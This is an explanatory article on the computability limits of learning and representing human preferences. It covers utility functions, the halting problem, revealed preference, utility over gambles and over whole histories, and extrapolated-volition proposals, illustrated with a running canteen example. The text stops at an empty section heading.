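# Computability limits on learning and representing human preferences

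## Background: preferences, value learning and computability

A machine that acts on behalf of people needs a way to learn and represent what they want. Research on the computability limits of learning and representing human preferences examines how much of this task no program can do, and how much is possible in principle but would take an impractical amount of time or data. The relevant theorems come from computability theory, which separates the problems that some program can solve from those that none can; complexity theory, which measures the time and memory a solution takes; and learning theory, which measures the data required. Few of these theorems are about people, so applying them first requires a formal description of preferences.

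### Preferences, rewards and policies

Suppose Maya's canteen serves curry, soup and salad. Her preference relation is a ranking that records, for any two dishes, which one she prefers or that she prefers neither. Theorists usually require the ranking to cover every pair and to be transitive, meaning that if she prefers curry to soup and soup to salad, she also prefers curry to salad. A utility function represents the ranking with numbers, say 3 for curry, 2 for soup and 1 for salad. If she is only choosing between known dishes, only the order of the numbers matters, so 30, 2 and 1 would describe her equally well. The gaps between the numbers matter when she has to choose between uncertain outcomes. If the canteen sells a closed box that holds curry or salad with equal probability, the first set of numbers gives the box an expected utility of 2, the same as soup. The second set gives it 15.5,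 so Maya should choose it over soup. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so doubling every number or adding 10 to each changes none of her choices.

Maya's choice of lunch today can also affect the value of tomorrow's lunch. In a simpler example without the salad, eating curry makes her unable to enjoy any lunch the next day. The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, she had curry yesterday or she did not), a set of actions (curry or soup), a probability for each move from one state to another under each action, and a reward function that gives a number to each pair of state and action. On an ordinary day curry earns 3 and soup earns 2, but on the day after a curry either dish earns 0. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The aim is a high total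 reward, where each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every day of delay.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Curry every day earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Alternating curry and soup earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, an average of 1.5 a day, whereas soup every day earns 2 a day. Curry followed by a spoilt day earns Maya 3, whereas soup on both days earns 2 + 2γ. If she is patient enough that γ is above one half, her best policy is therefore to eat soup every day, even though she likes curry more.

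A programmer could write Maya's reward function by hand for a machine that orders her lunch. That might work for a canteen with two dishes, but not for everything people care about. Value learning is the attempt to have a machine learn what people want from their choices, their answers to questions and their corrections instead. One branch of it, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. If Maya orders soup every day, she may like soup best, or she may prefer curry but be patient enough to avoid spoiling the next day's lunch. Both explanations fit equally well, so her reward function is not identifiable from these lunches, however many the machine observes. Observing what she orders on the eve of a fast would help, because there is no lunch the next day for a curry to spoil.

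### The halting problem

The standard formal model of a program in computability theory is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step, the current symbol and the machine's internal state determine which instruction it follows. The instruction specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machine can run for any number of steps. Turing machines can compute everything that programs in ordinary programming languages can, and according to the Church–Turing thesis, no other step-by-step method can compute more. A program is itself a finite string of symbols, so one program can take another as its input.

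The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program solves it. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof. If some procedure H always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write a program q that takes any program p as input. q first uses H to find out whether p halts when run on its own text. If H's answer is yes, q loops for ever; if the answer is no, q halts. If q halts when run on its own text, H's answer must have been no, which means that q does not halt. If q runs for ever, H's answer must have been yes, which means that q halts. Both cases contradict the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call the argument diagonal because, in a table with a row for each program and a column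 for each input, q differs from every row at the diagonal entry, where that row's program runs on its own text.

Hamkins and Nenu find neither the word "halt" nor the self-referential proof that the halting problem is undecidable in Turing's 1936 paper, though textbooks tend to credit the problem and the proof to it. Turing designed his machines to run for ever. He did prove, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a question equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential proof in 1952, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in a book by Martin Davis in 1958.

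The theorem rules out a single method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts. It still allows proofs that particular programs halt, and software tools produce such proofs for real code, including some Windows device drivers. Rice's theorem extends the impossibility from halting to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, but it too allows proofs about particular programs. Real computers have finite memory, and a machine with finitely many configurations must either stop or return to an earlier one, so its halting is decidable. But a machine with a million two-state components has $2^{1000000}$ configurations, a number of about 300,000 digits, so deciding halting this way is hopeless in practice.

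### Answers that converge without a signal

Utilities and rewards are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, so we need to define what it means to compute one. Requiring a program to output the digits in order works badly. Hamkins and Nenu illustrate the problem by adding 0.222... and 0.777... digit by digit. However many digits the program has read, a later pair may produce a carry, so it can't write even the first digit of the sum until that is settled. The modern definition instead requires approximations that converge at a known rate, with the *n*th within $1/2^n$ of the true value. A function is computable if a program can produce its value to any requested accuracy and then stop.

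Weaker notions of computability do not require a known rate of convergence. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value from below, and upper semicomputable if the estimates never rise and converge to it from above. A function with both properties is computable, because the gap between the two estimates bounds the error. A function is limit computable if the estimates converge to the true value but may move in either direction along the way. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, compare a program of this sort to an anytime algorithm. A user can stop it at any moment and take the preliminary answer, which is close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but the user does not know whether it has.

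A colleague who wants to know which dish will become Maya's regular lunch is in the same position. He always guesses the dish she ordered last. If Maya does settle on one, his guess is right from some day onwards, but he can't tell when that day has come. Even after six weeks of soup, he can't rule out that she will switch to salad in the spring.

The halting problem is limit computable in this way. A procedure runs the program with an initial guess of "never halts" and changes the guess to "halts" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and the final guess is always correct, but the procedure cannot confirm a guess of "never halts" at any finite time.

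### Oracles and the arithmetical hierarchy

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers, for any program, whether it halts. The idea goes back to *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1938), in which Turing declined to describe his oracle any further, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". His oracle was stronger than a halting oracle, since it could answer any question of the form "is there, for every number *x*, a number *y* such that ...?", where a program can check the condition. Turing then applied the diagonal argument to machines with access to this oracle and showed that there is a problem about them that they cannot decide. A stronger oracle would solve that problem, but the same argument would give a new problem that machines with the stronger oracle could not decide.

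The arithmetical hierarchy ranks uncomputable problems by the number of alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for all") in front of a condition that a program can check. $\Sigma_n$ contains questions with *n* alternating quantifiers that begin with "there is", and $\Pi_n$ contains those that begin with "for all". $\Delta_n$ contains questions that can be written in both forms. As an example, take programs that print one lunch order for every day, without end.

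| Level | Example | What an ordinary machine can do in general |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | Does the program order curry in the first thousand days? | Decide the question |
| $\Sigma_1$ | Does it ever order curry? | Confirm a yes, but not a no |
| $\Pi_1$ | Does it avoid curry for ever? | Confirm a no, but not a yes |
| $\Delta_2$ | Does it order curry at some point, and salad never? | Converge on the answer, without a signal |
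| $\Sigma_2$ | Does it give up curry for good after some day? | Not even converge |
| $\Pi_2$ | Does it keep coming back to curry, without end? | Not even converge |

With a halting oracle, a machine can decide every problem in $\Delta_2$ and confirm yes answers to problems in $\Sigma_2$. The limit computable problems are exactly those in $\Delta_2$, and an ordinary machine cannot approximate answers to problems beyond them. Leike and Hutter therefore require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, because they consider an ideal useless if no real machine can approximate it. This requirement seems hard to dispute, but it is weak, because a machine's approximations to a limit computable answer may stay wrong for longer than any bound that a program could compute in advance.

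### Description length, computing time and data

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A list of a million orders of soup has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. If Maya instead chose each order by tossing a coin, the complexity of the list would almost certainly be close to its length. Kolmogorov complexity is upper semicomputable but not computable. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but in general it cannot rule out that a shorter candidate still running will eventually halt with the right output.

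NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for them all. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300.

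The conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, was still unproved in early December 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has been refuted. It implied that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses, takes time exponential in the number *n* of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, and OpenAI announced its own refutation in the same week. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but proofs of NP-hardness are unaffected. Nothing has changed in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even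 the better version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class of rules, such as all the rankings Maya might have, is PAC-learnable if a learner can reach any chosen accuracy, with any chosen probability of success, from a number of random examples that can be bounded in advance. The guarantee covers new cases only if they come from the same source as the examples. This form of the definition limits the number of examples but not the computing time.

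### Four questions to ask of a claimed limit

The claim that a machine "cannot" learn what people want may rest on any of these ideas, and they differ a good deal in how much they rule out. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the limit remain with unlimited data of the same kind?
2. Does it remain with unlimited but finite computing time?
3. Does it remain with a halting oracle?
4. Does it remain when an approximate answer is enough?

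The answers to questions 1 to 3 give each kind of limit its own pattern.

| Kind of limit | Example | Unlimited data | Unlimited finite time | Halting oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether Maya, who always eats soup, prefers curry | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Computability | Whether a given lunch-ordering program ever orders curry | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Computing time | Finding 300 mutual friends | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
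| Data | Predicting Maya's choices after a handful of lunches | Disappears | Remains | Remains |

The words "of the same kind" matter because a limit of information is always relative to a type of evidence. More soup days would not settle Maya's taste for curry, but one lunch on the eve of a fast would. The computability row describes the mildest case. One halting oracle is not enough for a question at $\Sigma_2$ or $\Pi_2$, such as whether the program ever gives up curry for good.

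The table has no column for approximation because its effect varies within every row. A machine that wrongly infers that Maya loves soup will still order the right lunch in any normal week, and will go wrong only when circumstances change. Whether that counts as approximately right depends on what the machine is for. Where computability is the obstacle, one can often ask a weaker question that is computable, such as whether the program will order curry in the next thousand days, but allowing a margin of error does not always make a problem computable. Leike and Hutter prove that choosing the best action for AIXI, an idealised learning agent, is not even limit computable. Choosing an action within a fixed margin of the best is limit computable, but still not computable.

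Accepting approximate answers also has mixed effects on computing time. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow points out that current tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP). He treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, where an earlier generation would have given up. Yet for some problems, such as finding the largest group of people who are all friends with one another, even a rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case. The effect on data requirements is more predictable, since a learner that is allowed to err more often needs fewer examples.

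## Writing a preference down as a program

A machine can store only a finite description of what Maya wants. A list is enough to rank three dishes, but no finite list covers every quantity of food, every gamble or every possible future. To rank those, the machine needs a program that can compare options nobody has listed, and such a program may not exist for human preferences.

### Computable people and computable utilities

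The usual argument that a program could compute a person's choices starts from the brain. The brain is a physical system, and as far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical system to any accuracy. A person's choice depends on their brain and their situation, so a program could compute the choice, or its probability if chance plays a part. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, accepts the conclusion and describes humans, other animals and possibly some algorithms as "most likely computable agents". Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, thought the real limits were much tighter. In a letter reprinted in Velupillai's *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions* (2010), he called Turing computability "an outer boundary". He considered worst-case computing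 time a stricter boundary and average-case computing time a stricter one still, with what people manage in laboratory experiments well inside all of these.

A minority denies that any program could reproduce human thought. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence for any formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If the system is consistent, the sentence is true but the system cannot prove it. According to Lucas and Penrose, a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so no such system captures everything the mathematician knows. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some uncomputable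 physical process, which he hoped to find in a future theory of quantum gravity. The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To do better, the mathematician would have to know that a system rich enough to describe their own reasoning is consistent, and nobody has shown that people can know this. Most logicians reject the argument for this reason.

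The dispute hardly matters for Maya's actual choices, because she will make only finitely many in her life, and a program can reproduce any finite list of choices by containing the list. Computability is a substantial question only for a preference over infinitely many options, nearly all of which she will never face.

Even if a program can compute everything Maya does, she may not have a utility function. *Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis, 1981) repeats an example by the economist Marcel Richter, adapted here to a canteen. Maya picks soup from a menu of curry, soup and salad, but picks curry when the salad has run out. Two lines of code reproduce this behaviour, but no preference relation explains it, because if soup is at least as good as everything on the full menu, it should still be among her choices on the shorter one. Someone can also have a preference that no program can compute,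 even though their behaviour is computable. For example, they may want a certain button to be pressed at some point in history, and simply press it, but no program can work out, for every possible history, whether that wish comes true. The claim that Maya's behaviour is computable is therefore separate from the claim that she has a computable utility function, and much safer.

### Confirming a preference, but not a tie

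The clearest positive result comes from consumer theory. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, consider a consumer who ranks bundles of goods, such as lunches of soup and bread. The amount of each good can be any computable number from zero upwards, and the ranking covers every pair of bundles but allows ties. They call the preference computable if some program, given any two bundles, halts with a "yes" exactly when the consumer prefers the first to the second. Otherwise, the program may run forever. Under this definition, a preference is computable if and only if it has a computable utility function.

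Turning a utility function into a program for the preference is easy. The program calculates the utilities of both bundles more and more accurately, and outputs "yes" once the calculation shows that the first is higher. For the other direction, Richter and Wong build the utility function from comparisons. If Maya is indifferent between all bundles, any constant function will do. Otherwise, a program can list an endless series of yardstick bundles, no two of them tied, such that whenever Maya prefers one bundle to another, some yardstick falls between them. The program assigns each yardstick a fraction between 0 and 1, with higher fractions for the ones Maya prefers. To find the utility of a new bundle, it compares the bundle with all the yardsticks in parallel. Each better yardstick gives an upper bound on the utility, and each worse one gives a lower bound. A comparison with a tied yardstick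 never produces an answer, but at most one yardstick can tie, and the bounds converge without it.

The construction has to avoid ties because indifference is in general not computable. No program can decide, for every pair of computable numbers, whether the two are equal. If they differ, computing enough digits will eventually show it, but if they are equal, no finite number of digits can rule out a later difference. For example, suppose a bowl holds 1 litre of soup, plus another $1/2^n$ litres if a program *p* halts at step *n*. The amount is computable, since running *p* for *k* steps gives it to within $1/2^k$ litres. If Maya always prefers more soup, she is indifferent between this bowl and a plain litre exactly when *p* never halts. A program that could recognise all her ties would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

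Allowing a margin of error removes this limit. Suppose the machine must report either that one lunch is better or that their utilities are within 0.01 of each other. It can calculate each utility to within 0.002, declare a winner if the two estimates differ by more than 0.005, and otherwise report a near-tie. Its report is always true, although for some small differences either report would be. Unlike ties, however, near-ties are not transitive. In a series of a hundred lunches, each may be nearly tied with the next even though Maya clearly prefers the last to the first.

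Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, finds the same obstacle when probabilities can be measured only approximately. Suppose one box holds curry with probability *x* and salad otherwise, while another holds curry with probability exactly one half. Maya can find out only that *x* lies in some interval, though she can make the interval as narrow as she likes. If *x* is in fact one half, every interval contains values that would make the first box better and values that would make the second better, so she can never confirm either a preference or indifference. Prasad treats this inability to compare as a third possibility, which nobody can assert permanently because a narrower interval might still settle the matter. The classical theorem that derives expected utility from a few axioms then fails, because its proof treats a person who cannot rank any two lotteries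 as indifferent between all of them, a step that constructive logic does not allow. Prasad recovers a version of the theorem by assuming that one can say in advance whether the person is indifferent between all lotteries or prefers some lottery to another.

Whether a computable preference has a computable utility function also depends on the setting. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that, on spaces such as the space of consumption bundles, every continuous ranking has a continuous utility function. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) shows that the computable counterpart of such a theorem can fail, by giving a ranking that a program can represent but for which no program computes a utility function. Under Richter and Wong's conditions, every computable preference has a computable utility function, so the counterexample must violate at least one of those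 conditions. A claim that preferences "have no computable utility" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the space of options and what counts as having the ranking as a program.

### Priorities without exchange rates

Continuity is an assumption in Debreu's theorem, but for Richter and Wong it is a consequence. If a computable preference ranks one lunch above another, the ranking survives any sufficiently small change to either lunch. The reason is roughly that the program must say "yes" after reading finitely many digits, and then it must also say "yes" for any other amounts that begin with the same digits. (In their model the program receives each amount as the text of another program, which it could search for further clues, but by a theorem of Yiannis Moschovakis even that cannot produce a jump.)

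Strict priorities violate this condition. Suppose Maya always prefers the lunch with more soup and considers the bread only when the amounts of soup are equal. She prefers a litre of soup with bread to a litre without it, but any extra soup in the second lunch, however little, reverses the ranking. Her preference is therefore not continuous, and so not computable. People who say that safety comes first and cost matters only between equally safe options are describing a preference of this form.

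No program can apply Maya's rule exactly to quantities of unlimited precision, but this limit is mild in practice. If the canteen's scales measure in whole millilitres, a program can easily test whether two amounts of soup are equal, and so can apply the rule. Alternatively, the machine can count one millilitre of soup as worth a kilogram of bread. For lunches with less than a kilogram of bread, this gives a wrong answer only when the amounts of soup differ by less than a millilitre.

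### What purchases can reveal

A machine that learns from behaviour can observe purchases but not utilities. If Maya buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids cycles among these preferences. For example, if she buys A when she could afford B, and B when she could afford C, she may not buy C when she could afford A. In classical economics, the axiom characterises the behaviour of a rational consumer.

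Requiring the utility function to be computable adds no condition when there are finitely many observations. Richter and Wong prove that if Maya spends her whole budget each time and her purchases satisfy the Strong Axiom, then there is a computable utility function that every one of those purchases maximises. The proof turns the observations into a finite system of inequalities, and if the system has a solution in real numbers, it also has one in computable numbers.

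For infinitely many observations, the Strong Axiom no longer guarantees a computable utility function. Richter and Wong use a demand rule by Leonid Hurwicz and Marcel Richter that is computable, always spends the whole budget and satisfies the axiom at every combination of prices and income. Under this rule, the bundle (1, 0) is better than a bundle *y*, while *y* is better than each of a sequence of bundles that come arbitrarily close to (1, 0). Any utility function for these choices would have to drop suddenly next to (1, 0), so it would not be continuous and therefore could not be computable.

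These results mean that no finite record of purchases could show that Maya has an uncomputable utility function. If her purchases violate the axiom, no utility function fits them, and if they satisfy it, a computable one does. A value learner that considers only computable utility functions can therefore explain any finite set of consistent purchases, but it may pick the wrong function, since many others will fit the same purchases.

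### Choosing the best option

A computable utility function may have no computable maximiser on a computable budget, which means that no program can approximate a best bundle to arbitrary precision. Richter and Wong attribute this result to Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s, and prove that the problem disappears if the utility function is quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. This is a standard assumption about consumers, but it can fail. Maya, for example, may like tea and orange juice but dislike them mixed. Given a bound on how fast utility can change between nearby bundles, a program can still find a bundle whose utility is within any chosen margin of the best, even where it cannot approximate the best bundle itself.

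Lewis proved a more negative result by letting menus vary. In his model, a menu can be infinite and is given as a program that decides which options are on it. He showed that no program computes a non-trivial rational choice rule over such menus, even when the preference has a computable representation and the set of best options on each individual menu is computable.

As a simplified example, suppose a canteen always offers soup, and offers curry number *n* only if a program *p* halts at exactly step *n*. Maya likes all the curries equally, and better than soup. Running *p* for *n* steps shows whether curry *n* is on the menu. But soup is Maya's best option only if *p* never halts, so a program that found the best option on every menu of this kind would solve the halting problem. Lewis proves a stronger bound in *Relatively Recursive Rational Choice* (1981). He shows that the full choice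 rule is at least as hard as the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle, so it is not even limit computable.

Tolerating a small error does not help in this example, because the difference in value between curry and soup can be arbitrarily large. Restricting menus to finite written lists does help, because the machine can then compare the entries one by one and pick one within any chosen margin of the best. The difficulty comes from searching the menu, since Maya's taste is very simple.

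In *Uncomputability and undecidability in economic theory*, Velupillai (2009) concludes more broadly that "rational choice, understood as maximizing choice, is undecidable", on the grounds that the preference ordering is undecidable. But Richter and Wong's theorem shows that an ordering can be undecidable in this sense and still have a computable utility function. This is possible because a program can confirm every strict preference without being able to recognise ties. In *Computable Demand*, Richter and Wong acknowledge that other approaches to computability had led to negative results, and present their own theory of demand as proof that a positive theory is possible.

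Lewis extended a result Gerald Kramer published in 1974 about much weaker machines. Kramer's machine has a fixed number of internal states, reads a finite list of options from a tape, and must print the best one. If there are infinitely many possible options and no two are tied, some of their names will be too long for the machine to store, and it will treat two differently ranked options as the same. The result technically applies to every real computer, but it makes no practical difference when the number of options is finite and their names fit into memory.

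### Gambles

The theorem on soup and bread does not cover risk, and most consequential choices are risky. The standard foundation for expected utility, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that a person can rank all gambles with known probabilities, that mixing the same third gamble into two others does not reverse their order, and that no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. Under these assumptions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not in general give a way to calculate that function.

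Lopez-Wild gives precise conditions under which a preference has a computable utility function. The outcomes must form a computable Polish space, which roughly means that a program can approximate every outcome by simple ones and calculate the distances between the simple ones. The real numbers are an example. A simple gamble gives rational probabilities to finitely many simple outcomes. The preference must be continuous, and a single program must be able to list, for any simple gamble, the gambles the person strictly prefers to it and those the person likes strictly less. If the preference also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions, it has a utility function that is computable, continuous, and unique up to the choice of zero point and unit.

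The machine can measure an outcome's utility by comparing it with mixtures of two others. Let salad have utility 0 and curry utility 1, so that a box with probability *q* of curry and otherwise salad has utility *q*. The classical proof shows that some box is exactly as good as soup, but to find that box the machine would have to recognise a tie. It can avoid this by comparing soup with two boxes in parallel, one with *q* = 1/3 and one with *q* = 2/3. At most one of them can tie with soup, so at least one comparison finishes and rules out at least a third of the range. After twelve such rounds, the machine knows the utility of soup to within 0.01. It can do this using only Maya's answers, without access to the program that produces them. Similarly, Lopez-Wild's proof treats the preference relation as an oracle and computes the utility function from it.

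Lopez-Wild proves the converse, that a computable utility function yields a preference of the required kind, when the space of outcomes is computably compact. This means that whenever an endless computable list of regions covers the space, a program can find a finite part of the list that also covers it. It is not known whether the converse holds without this condition. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether a similar result holds for Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their choices.

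### Wishes about the whole future

Some wishes concern the entire course of events, such as the wish that a language never die out. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses the example of a button to show how little of such a wish a computable utility function can express. In a slightly simplified version, a history is worth 10 if someone presses the button on any day, however late, and 0 if nobody does. (In Demski's version, a history in which nobody presses it is worth −10.) A history can be written as an endless string with a 1 for each day on which someone presses the button and a 0 for every other day.

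Suppose a program could compute this utility to within 1. Given the string of zeros, it must halt and print a number no greater than 1 after reading only finitely many days, say the first thousand. If someone instead presses the button for the first time on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, but the true utility is 10. Allowing a larger margin of error does not help until it reaches 5, when the program could print 5 every time without reading anything.

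The utility is still lower semicomputable, because a program can approach it from below by printing 0 every day until it finds a 1, and 10 from then on. If Maya instead wants nobody ever to press the button, a program can approach the utility only from above. If she wants people to press it infinitely many times, no program's estimates converge to the right value for every history.

Discounting makes the wish computable. Suppose the first press is worth $10 \times 0.9^n$ if it comes after *n* days. If the first 66 days contain no press, any later press is worth less than 0.01, so a program that needs only this accuracy can stop reading. But discounting also changes the wish, because the original valued a press equally whenever it came, and now each day of delay reduces the value by a tenth. With a discount factor of 0.999, the program has to read almost 19 years of history for the same accuracy,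 and a press a century from now is still worth practically nothing, although the original wish gave it the full 10. Anyone who uses discounting should check that the person whose wish it is shares this bias against the distant future.

All of this follows from continuity, since a computable utility function cannot depend much on what happens after some finite point. This restriction is useful because it makes computable objectives in reinforcement learning PAC-learnable. However, continuity does not guarantee a finite expected utility. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) considers computable utility functions without an upper or lower bound, whose expectations fail to converge under a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment.

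Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility, not against wishes like the one about the button. On this view, a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a number to every complete physical state of the world. As an alternative, he proposes a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which an agent assigns values directly to events, such as "someone presses the button this week", and never has to evaluate a complete history. The values have to be coherent, meaning that the value of an event is the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific events that make it up.

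For example, suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to nobody ever pressing the button, 1/4 to a first press on day 1, 1/8 to a first press on day 2, and so on. The expected utility is 5 at the start. After $n$ days without a press, it is $10/(1+2^n)$, which gives 3.33 after one day, 2 after two and 1.11 after three. The agent can calculate all these values, although no program computes the underlying utility of a history.

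The example works because the agent's beliefs are so simple, and one reviewer of the post gives a case in which they are not. Someone picks a random program by tossing a coin for each symbol, and presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. It is easy to generate such histories and to calculate the probability of any finite stretch of one. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which is not computable. The agent's expected utility is ten times that number. So moving from histories to expectations does not remove the limit in general, though a program can approach this particular expectation from below. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions while the theory of agents with computable ones is still so poorly understood.

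In a later comment, Demski called the contrast in the post a false dichotomy that he had set up for illustration. He argued that uncomputable utilities seem strange if utility is a function of worlds, but more natural if it is a coherent set of expectations about events. His preferred version uses logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them without limit. He conceded that when delay has some benefit, an agent of this type might put off pressing the button forever while still believing, without incoherence, that it will press it one day.

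### Preferences with gaps

So far, Maya has either preferred one of any two options or been indifferent between them. As Lopez-Wild notes, critics have long considered this unrealistic, either because it demands too much of a finite mind or because some options have no common measure. Suppose Maya cannot decide between cello lessons and Greek lessons. If she were indifferent, adding a free dictionary to the Greek lessons should make her choose them. If she still cannot decide, her preference has a gap. Richter and Wong's theorem then does not apply to her, because they assume that whenever she prefers one option to another, any third option is either worse than the first or better than the second. Maya prefers Greek with the dictionary to Greek without it, but for her the cello is neither worse than Greek with the dictionary nor better than Greek without it.

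No single utility function can represent such a preference in full, but a set of functions can. One might reflect how much Maya values music and another how much she values languages, and she prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. If the set is finite and its members are computable, a program can confirm each of her strict preferences by computing until every function ranks the same option higher. It can also confirm a conflict, by finding one function that ranks the cello strictly higher and another that ranks Greek strictly higher, but no program can confirm a tie in general. Incomplete preferences therefore create no new computability limit here, although a machine that assigns a single number to every option will misrepresent them, however accurately it computes those numbers.

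Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are the wrong thing to represent. In their view, a preference leaves out the content of the values behind it, a utility function forces values that may be incommensurable onto one scale, and rationality does not require anyone to maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. If Maya orders soup because the cook who makes the curry is on strike, a record that she prefers soup to curry omits her reason, which a helpful machine would most need to know once the strike ends.

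A utility function can treat "curry during a strike" and "curry" as different outcomes with different utilities, but it then has to recognise a strike when one occurs. Demski makes a similar point about the reductive view, on which a utility function defined on particles would need its own detectors for things like beauty and consciousness. Much of the work is then in describing outcomes, and the theorems on ranking them assume that these descriptions already exist.

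Replacing preferences with standards does not avoid the limits of computability either. A machine can check the rule "ask before spending more than 20 euros" against a finite record. But the rule "never order anything that will eventually make someone ill" has the same form as the wish that nobody will ever press the button, so a machine can at best discover that it has broken the rule.

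## Preferences defined by ideal reflection

Maya may prefer the curry only because she doesn't know it contains peanuts, to which she is allergic. A machine that follows her present ranking would then harm her. Many proposals therefore target what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommend theories of this type as a promising basis for machine ethics. A programmer who adopts such a theory no longer has to write down Maya's values, but the machine has to work out where a long process of thought would end.

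### Reflection as a computation

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so his decision is A but his volition is B. To work out Fred's volition, a machine needs a procedure that takes a description of his mind, adds what the machine knows about the world, and outputs what he would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the dynamic. Applied to everyone, it should find what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer.

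The machine should act on the extrapolation only where it converges and people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a volition is because of chance, missing information or intractable computation, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one. If spread and muddle together grow too large, the machine should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. The programmers write only an initial dynamic, whose main task is to find out what procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that procedure.

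Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a machine's goal precisely in terms of ideal reflection. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a machine's values indirectly, by reference to something like an idealised deliberation. In Christiano's version, an emulation of a human brain deliberates in a hypothetical environment with access to enormous computing power. The machine's utility function is defined as the one the emulation eventually decides on. Nobody has to run the deliberation, because the definition picks out a mathematical object, much as "the $10^{100}$th digit of π" picks out a digit that nobody has computed. The machine reasons about that object as well as it can.

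Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He later also worried that a machine might be able to gain power but unable to reason about so abstract a definition, and that emulated people in such strange conditions might reach bad conclusions.

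A definition of this type must also state when the deliberation ends. If it ends after a fixed number of steps, the result is computable, however large the number. If it ends when the emulated person announces a decision, a program can compute the result provided the announcement comes, but predicting whether it will come is a case of the halting problem. A third option is to use the view the person eventually settles on, without requiring an announcement.

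### A search that may succeed late

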